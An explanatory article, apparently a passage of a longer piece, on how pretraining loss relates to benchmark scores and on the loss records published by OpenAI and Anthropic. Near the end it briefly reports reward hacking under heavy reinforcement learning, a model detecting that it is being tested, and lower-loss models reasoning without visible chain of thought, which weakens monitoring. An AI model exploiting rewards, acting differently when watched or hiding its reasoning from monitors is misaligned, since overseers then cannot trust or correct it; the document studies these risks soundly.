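The predictions were within about 2 points for the first four tasks, but off by an average of 6.9 points for the other four. Bhagia and colleagues link the larger errors to noisier tests, on which scores vary more from one checkpoint to the next. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because all four predictions for the ARC science tests were too low, by 8 to 11 points. Bhagia and colleagues attribute this to two errors that added up, since the method predicted too high a loss on these questions and then too low an accuracy for that loss. They also left out two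 tasks on which the small models did not improve steadily.

Krajewski and colleagues regard this build-up of errors as a reason to leave loss out. In December 2025, they reported 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, in which they predicted accuracy directly from training compute C:

−ln Q = A ÷ C^α

Here Q is accuracy corrected for guessing, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems where the answer has to match exactly.

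Their formula has the same form as the exact-match calculation. If the loss L on each token of an n-token answer falls towards zero as k·C^(−α), then a success rate of Q = exp(−n·L) gives −ln Q = n·k·C^(−α), which is their law with A equal to n·k. They chose the formula because it fitted, not because they derived it this way, and it also fits multiple-choice tests, where the derivation doesn't apply. Still, the formula shows that scores can rise in an S-shaped curve while an underlying quantity improves smoothly.

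Task scores look much more orderly in these results than the 39% figure suggests, partly because the conditions were easier. Krajewski and colleagues held the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, fitted each data mixture separately, and used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. They showed that scores are predictable within one way of building models, but this doesn't establish that two models built in different ways will have equal scores at equal loss.

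Noise sets a limit to any such prediction. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a way to measure it:

signal-to-noise ratio = relative spread between models ÷ relative spread within one model

The spread between models is calculated from the final scores of several models trained with similar compute. The spread within a model is calculated from the scores of its last few checkpoints, which should be almost equally capable. If scores differ by 4% between models and by 4% between checkpoints of one model, the benchmark can't be used to tell the models apart. The paper found that small experiments led to the right choice more often on benchmarks with a higher ratio of between-model spread to within-model spread, and that noisier scores for the large model went with larger errors in predicting those scores. An apparent mismatch between two models with similar losses may only be the kind of variation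 seen between checkpoints.

### Floors, ceilings and small tests

A test can measure progress only between its floor, where models guess, and its ceiling, where they get everything right. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an openly published 7-billion-parameter model, tracks 54 checkpoints of one pretraining run on eleven benchmarks. Because the scores all come from the same model before any post-training, the fall in loss is the same for every benchmark. Each figure in the table is a percentage averaged over five neighbouring checkpoints.

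| Benchmark | Start | About 1 trillion tokens | About 2.5 trillion | End, about 4 trillion | Gain in the last 1.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 26.37 | 48.32 | 56.94 | 59.52 | 2.58 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 50.71 | 65.98 | 66.14 | 68.98 | 2.84 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 11.52 | 38.64 | 57.12 | 59.09 | 1.97 |
| GSM-Symbolic (varied school maths) | 1.20 | 25.60 | 49.20 | 64.00 | 14.80 |
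| HumanEval (programming) | 13.66 | 28.29 | 36.46 | 43.54 | 7.08 |

Scores on MMLU and WinoGrande started at chance, which is 25% and 50% respectively. Over the last 1.7 trillion tokens, HumanEval gained almost three times as many points as MMLU, so judging by MMLU alone would make pretraining look as if it had nearly stopped working.

Part of this difference comes from the scoring scale. Correcting MMLU for guessing raises its gain from 2.58 points to 3.4. The gain on HumanEval is still about twice as large, even after converting both scores to log-odds, which adjusts for points being harder to gain near either end of a scale. MMLU was also not near its ceiling, since the model still got two fifths of the questions wrong. The slowdown could mean that a 7-billion-parameter model was reaching the limit of how many facts it could store. The training data may also have contributed, since the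 developers had increased the share of code and mathematics after the first trillion tokens.

The two sets of school maths problems test similar skills, but the gain was 1.97 points on one and 14.80 on the other, which is a reason not to read too much into single numbers. The developers used only 50 GSM-Symbolic problems, so each is worth 2 points. If the problems are independent and the true success rate is 50%, chance alone gives a standard error of 7 points with 50 problems, compared with 1.3 points for the 1,425 questions from MMLU. Testing every checkpoint on the same questions makes comparisons somewhat more reliable than this, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other questions of the same kind.

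### When loss rises and scores improve

Like test scores, average loss can give a false impression, most clearly when developers train a model on the same text many times. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary language models with diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage instead of always predicting the next one, in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. They trained an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss reached a minimum and then rose, the usual sign that a model is memorising its training text, but its scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving.

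After the turning point, the model's loss rose on the right answers but rose faster on the wrong ones, which again explains the mismatch. For example, if the loss on the right answer rises from 3.0 to 4.0 nats and the loss on the wrong one rises from 3.5 to 5.0, the right answer becomes less probable overall but goes from 1.6 to 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one. Ni and colleagues suggest that repetition makes a model overconfident about some stretches of text, so its loss is high where it is wrong. They expect these errors to fall mostly on tokens that don't matter for the task, but present this as a hypothesis.

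Diffusion models also overfit eventually, but much later than ordinary models. One with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same 1 billion tokens 480 times, reached 56% on HellaSwag and 33% on MMLU, compared with 41% and 29% for an ordinary model. We can't use loss to tell which kind of model is better, because diffusion training gives only an upper bound on the loss of the whole text, while an ordinary model's loss is exact.

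After loss starts to rise, task scores eventually fall too. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports a separate experiment in which an ordinary model's validation loss began to rise after about 10,000 training steps, while its scores on HellaSwag and PIQA began to fall after about 30,000. The rising loss was therefore an early sign that scores would fall, but stopping training at the minimum loss would have been too soon for those tasks.

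Much of the research on repeated data chooses models by that minimum. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Nexus team) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens. Loss was lowest after 16 passes, and they describe further training as counterproductive. They had good reason to rely on loss, because benchmark scores are very noisy for models this small. But given Ni's results, the model may still have been getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones after that point.

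Until loss reaches its minimum, there is less sign that it conflicts with task scores. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) changed how training handles repeated text, for instance by combining documents into new sequences on every pass. This lowered both validation loss and bits per byte on the correct HellaSwag answers at three model sizes. Bits per byte on the correct answers is smooth and avoids the problems of exact matching, but it ignores the wrong options. In Ni's experiment, it would have got worse while accuracy improved.

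### Splitting loss into ranking and confidence

Overconfidence raises the loss without changing which token a model thinks most likely. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, separate the two effects. For each position in a text, they count how many tokens the model considered more probable than the right one. Let pₑ be the share of positions where that number is e, and let Qₑ be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the right token there. C is the sum of all the Qₑ, and qₑ = Qₑ ÷ C. The average loss is then exactly

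L = −Σ pₑ ln pₑ + Σ pₑ ln(pₑ ÷ qₑ) − ln C

The first term, error-entropy, depends only on how highly the model ranks the right tokens. The second, self-alignment, is small if the model's probabilities match how often the token at each rank is right. The third, confidence, shrinks as the model gives more probability to the right tokens overall.

For example, suppose two models both rank the right token first at 75% of positions and second at the other 25%.

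| | Cautious model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right token when it ranks first | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the right token when it ranks second | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Error-entropy | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Self-alignment | 0.052 | 0.424 |
| Confidence term, −ln C | 0.083 | 0.030 |
| Average loss | 0.697 | 1.016 |

The overconfident model's loss is 0.32 nats higher, although both models would write the same text if they always chose their most probable token.

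Yan and colleagues calculated the three terms for 32 public models of very different sizes and tested how well a power law in the number of parameters described each term. In the table, a value of 1 means a perfect fit.

| Validation text | Average loss | Error-entropy | Self-alignment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| C4 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
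| GitHub (code) | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Only error-entropy fell steadily as models grew. It made up nearly 90% of the loss in small models but a smaller share in large ones. The researchers think loss falls more slowly than expected at large sizes because a larger share of it comes from parts that don't improve.

If that is right, a loss curve could flatten while models kept getting better at ranking the right token first. But error-entropy fitted only slightly better than ordinary loss overall, and within two of the three model families it fitted slightly worse on C4. The fits also had no constant for irreducible loss, and irreducible loss would also flatten the curves of large models.

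Yan and colleagues argue that error-entropy reflects ability best because common ways of adjusting a model's output change the probabilities of tokens but not their order. That holds for a model that always writes its most probable token, but when a model makes many attempts at a problem, the probabilities also affect how soon it finds a good answer. Error-entropy also measures how concentrated the right tokens' ranks are rather than how high they are, so a model that always ranked the right token second would have an error-entropy of zero. The experiments compare the three terms with model size, not with benchmark scores, so the link to ability remains untested.

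### What smoother measures leave unexplained

Exact matching can greatly enlarge a small difference between two models, but it can't create one. With 2 billion parameters, the stacked model, which was built with copied layers, solved 38.2% of the maths word problems, and the standard model solved 27.1%. If each solution took 50 tokens and the success formula held, the stacked model would need a loss only 0.007 nats lower per token on those solutions to produce this 11-point gain. Scoring can therefore account for the size of the gap, but the stacked model's lead has to come from what the models learned, because its average loss on ordinary text was slightly higher than the standard model's.

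It is clearer that the effect of training data isn't just a result of scoring. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with equal validation loss differed in their loss on the correct answers, which is measured without marking answers right or wrong. Such a comparison still depends on the choice of validation text, but they averaged over five texts. At least some loss thresholds aren't just a result of scoring either, since Du and colleagues found that the probability of the right option stayed flat before the threshold.

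The way loss and tasks are scored is a good explanation for sudden jumps on tasks with long answers, scores that stall on one test while climbing on another, and small differences on small benchmarks. It also explains how a model's validation loss can rise for a while as its multiple-choice scores improve. It can't explain why models with the same average loss give different probabilities to the right answers, and it has nothing to do with what a product gains from post-training.

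For harder tasks, nobody yet has a smooth measure that would settle how much of the mismatch comes from scoring. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that task loss requires a fixed set of answers, and that it is unclear whether task loss follows the performance people care about. A model may solve a programming problem with code that looks nothing like the reference solution, in which case its loss on the reference would be a poor measure of its ability. The same paper notes that earlier methods of predicting scores had not been tried on graduate-level science questions or olympiad programming, which require the kind of reasoning on which models with equal loss seem most likely to differ.

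## What the loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic show

For years the leading AI companies kept their pretraining losses secret, so outsiders could not tell whether loss had stopped falling while products kept improving. OpenAI published its loss record on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic responded with its own on 4 December. In both records, loss stays almost level for a time while capability scores rise, and then loss falls again in 2026.

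### OpenAI's source-code test

OpenAI tests its base models on a fixed sample of its own source code, which it keeps out of training. Because the code is private, it is unlikely to have entered the training data from the web. OpenAI's researchers relied on this code long before they published any results. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an OpenAI discussion of that model's training, quotes them calling the codebase their best held-out text and joking that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

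The first two losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other losses and the scores come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Anthropic's charts by the Chinese news site 机器之心. The scores are on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Year | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability index |
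|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

If these are natural-log losses per token, as Raschka describes them, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, 41% for o3 and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

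By this measure, OpenAI's products plateaued. *Don't Worry About the Vase* concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. But OpenAI could still train better predictors. GPT-4.5, which came out two months before o3, predicted the test code clearly better than o3's base model, yet scored 12 points lower on the index.

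### Pachocki's case for loss

Pachocki argues that the methods developers apply after pretraining mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. On this view, loss measures how much intelligence there is to harness. The years of flat loss fit this view because o1 and o3 got more out of a base model about as good as GPT-4o's.

He also has practical reasons, which 机器之心 summarises. One number covers many abilities and doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do. Developers can use it as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and they can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model may become dangerous.

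His main example is a model with a loss of about 0.76 that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The example is suggestive, but OpenAI presumably also improved its post-training between o3 and that model, so the results don't show how much the better base model contributed. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complaining that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A falling loss may be a sign that new abilities are coming, but it doesn't show which ones.

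According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. The loss test requires a model to predict the next token of existing code without reasoning first, so it does not measure whatever o1 and o3 gained by learning to reason in writing.

### Seven times faster since February 2026

Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. They left out the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and about 0.156 a year on the second, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, since 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

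The first line averages over a fall in loss of about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a fall of only about 0.01 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3, so steep falls are not new in OpenAI's record. The second line covers only about nine months, which is too short to tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump.

gw argues for a single jump. The change coincides with a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026 and which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI couldn't use those improvements until it had fixed its problems with large training runs, their effects would all have arrived together. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation and faults METR for leaving it out.

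On that account, the fairest rate is an average over the whole period. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by 0.143, or about 0.057 a year. That is still more than twice the slope of METR's first line, but about a third of the slope of the second. At this average rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 into Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in about seven months, compared with about two and a half months at the faster rate.

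Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. OpenAI's model names allow a crude estimate. According to *GPT 4.5*, each whole version number stood for a hundredfold increase in compute, so half a version should mean about a tenfold increase. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.034 below GPT-4's. At that rate, reaching GPT-6.2 Astra's loss from GPT-4.5's would take more than three further tenfold increases. Better methods or data therefore probably account for much of the fall in loss in 2026.

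The timing of gains in ability doesn't match that of reductions in loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its public index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, when reasoning models were on the rise and OpenAI's loss was flat. When loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the index did not speed up to the same extent, as METR also pointed out. This means that a given drop in loss isn't always worth the same number of index points, but it doesn't by itself show that loss and ability are no longer related.

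The blogger nostalgebraist breaks the index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. OpenAI's loss record fits this explanation well, since its base models were not improving at the time.

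### Anthropic's record

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared. 机器之心 gives these values for Claude models.

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
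| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
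| Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

According to the reference entry *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the index uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results link the private benchmarks to the public ones, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal setup but OpenAI's models only in their public one, so it is safer to compare scores within one company than between the two.

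机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as much steeper in 2026. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by 0.063 in 37 months, or about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the internal model of November, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. This comparison probably overstates the change somewhat, because the chart places released models at their release dates, some time after training.

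For the seven models since June 2026 that have both a loss figure and an index score, the correlation between the two is −0.95, and each 0.01 drop in loss goes with a gain of about 5.6 index points. This is weak evidence of a link, because both improved over the same months. There are also exceptions. Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher than the August internal model with almost the same loss, and Opus 5.5 scored 1.6 points higher than the August model despite having a higher loss.

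Kaplan nevertheless calls loss an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He thinks it is a far better guide to ability than the total compute of a training run. According to Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which is fewer than outsiders had assumed. Better algorithms have improved the models more than larger training runs have.

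### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan mainly objects that a limit based on loss leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses within 0.002 of one another, yet their index scores rose by 22 points. The scores of the three Claude Sonnet models rose by 10.5 points with no change in loss. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's abilities but no maximum.

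A better base model also seems to help, judging by the same figures. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, but GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower and scored 10 points higher. It came out nine months later, so some of those points may come from better post-training. But OpenAI gained more than twice as many points by turning a base model with GPT-4o's loss into the reasoning model o3.

Ivanov estimated the division more systematically for 19 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. His formula, which predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its base model's loss, explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress would have happened even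 if loss had not changed.

In Ivanov's formula, the release date stands in for everything that improved over time apart from average loss. That includes post-training and longer chains of thought, but also any improvement in the base models that doesn't show up in average loss. His estimate therefore doesn't show whether the gains came from post-training or from better prediction of hard tokens. It also covers only the period after the first reasoning models appeared, which may be why it is so much lower than the 22 points OpenAI gained in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3.

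Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the loss without changing what the finished product can do. They could alter how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add extra terms to the training objective, or train the model by text diffusion instead of next-token prediction. They could also let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text.

A small mismatch in format can noticeably raise a model's average loss. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a code sample are headers and layout marks, and a new model has learned a different convention for them. If its loss on those tokens is 3 nats higher, its average loss rises by 0.03 nats, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A little further training would teach it the sample's convention, so the mismatch would barely affect the finished product. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a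 model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable.

Kaplan worries that a worse loss doesn't hurt a company's business, because customers don't pay for low loss, though he doesn't expect companies to cheat outright. To lower its score on a capability index, by contrast, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. This is less of a concern for the historical record, because no limit had yet given companies a reason to inflate their loss. The same kind of shift could still have happened by accident whenever a company changed its training methods.

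The third objection is about safety. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies could turn to smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning, and the resulting models may exploit flaws in the rewards. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, those with stronger base models scored lower for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to detect that it was being tested. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

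### What models can do without writing out their reasoning

Index scores reflect both the base model and later training. Researchers can see more of the base model's contribution by giving a finished model problems and requiring it to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

On such tests, scores are strongly linked to loss. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower base perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of this. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of that post, mentions a check on 25 open-weight models. It also estimates that OpenAI's unreleased model can do tasks without visible reasoning that take a person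 about 25 minutes (range 15 to 50).

This is some of the best support for Pachocki's view that loss measures something real underneath the products. It also means that lower loss has a downside for safety, because developers rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

Loss does not fully explain ability even here. draganover notes that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a design that reasoned better than expected from its loss in much smaller experiments by Saunshi and colleagues. According to Barlark, GPT-6 Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend among earlier OpenAI models on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 8 above it on another. OpenAI includes the Astra models in its own trend line, which makes them look ordinary. There are too few earlier models for the exact number of standard deviations to mean much, and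 the information about OpenAI's design comes only from press reports. But if those reports are right, architecture has changed the relation between loss and ability in one of the strongest models on the market.

### Explaining the flat years

The simplest explanation for the longest runs of equal loss is a reused base model. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss as each other to three decimal places, and the three Sonnets also match one another. Separate training runs could produce such a match, but three in a row would be quite a coincidence. If the products in each group share a base, their losses are the same on every token, hard or easy. The equal averages then can't conceal an improvement on hard tokens, and the higher scores must come from later training or from more computation when answering. This makes post-training the best explanation for most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

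Better prediction of hard tokens could explain more of the gain in task scores where the base models clearly differ. The loss of o3 is 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's. A fall of 2 nats on one token in a thousand would produce that difference, but so would a tiny improvement on every token, or chance. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, as Don't Worry About the Vase notes. If token losses have a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average over 100,000 tokens has a standard error of about 0.006. Testing every model on the same tokens makes comparisons more precise, but a difference of 0.002 is still too small to interpret with much confidence.

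The much larger fall in 2026, 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, is just as ambiguous. Every token could have become about 15% more probable, or 7% of tokens could have improved by 2 nats while the rest stayed the same. Accounts of the two companies' records include only an average loss for each model, with no breakdown by token, so they don't show whether progress is concentrated in a small, hard part of the text.

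OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected the loss figures for it, which could explain part of the plateau after GPT-4. If the new tokenizer splits the test code into 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's 0.904 corresponds to 0.877 on the old scale. The correction would not change the comparison between GPT-4o, o1 and o3, because they share a tokenizer.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that OpenAI's curve is an artefact. Recent models train more on code, which could lower their loss on code without making them better predictors in general. That might exaggerate the fall in 2026, but it doesn't explain the flat years well, because extra code should have lowered loss then too. Ivanov also got nearly the same estimate whether he measured loss on code, web text or a miscellaneous mix, which counts against Ord's suspicion. But OpenAI's test is narrower than any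 of Ivanov's, because it comes from a single company's codebase.

OpenAI and Anthropic could settle much of this with data they probably already have. A list of which products share a base model would show where a hidden gain is possible. Losses in bits per byte on several kinds of text, with each training run's date and compute, would test the tokenizer and code explanations and gw's account of the sudden fall.

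To test the hard-token explanation, the companies would have to compare the losses of successive base models token by token. They could do this without revealing any code, by using an independent model to group the tokens by difficulty and publishing the average loss for each group. The most informative experiment would apply one post-training recipe to two old base models, such as those of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and to the base of GPT-6.2 Astra. If all three then scored about the same, the flat loss of 2023 to 2025 did little to hold back OpenAI's models. If the Astra version scored much higher, its lead would measure the gain from better pretraining.
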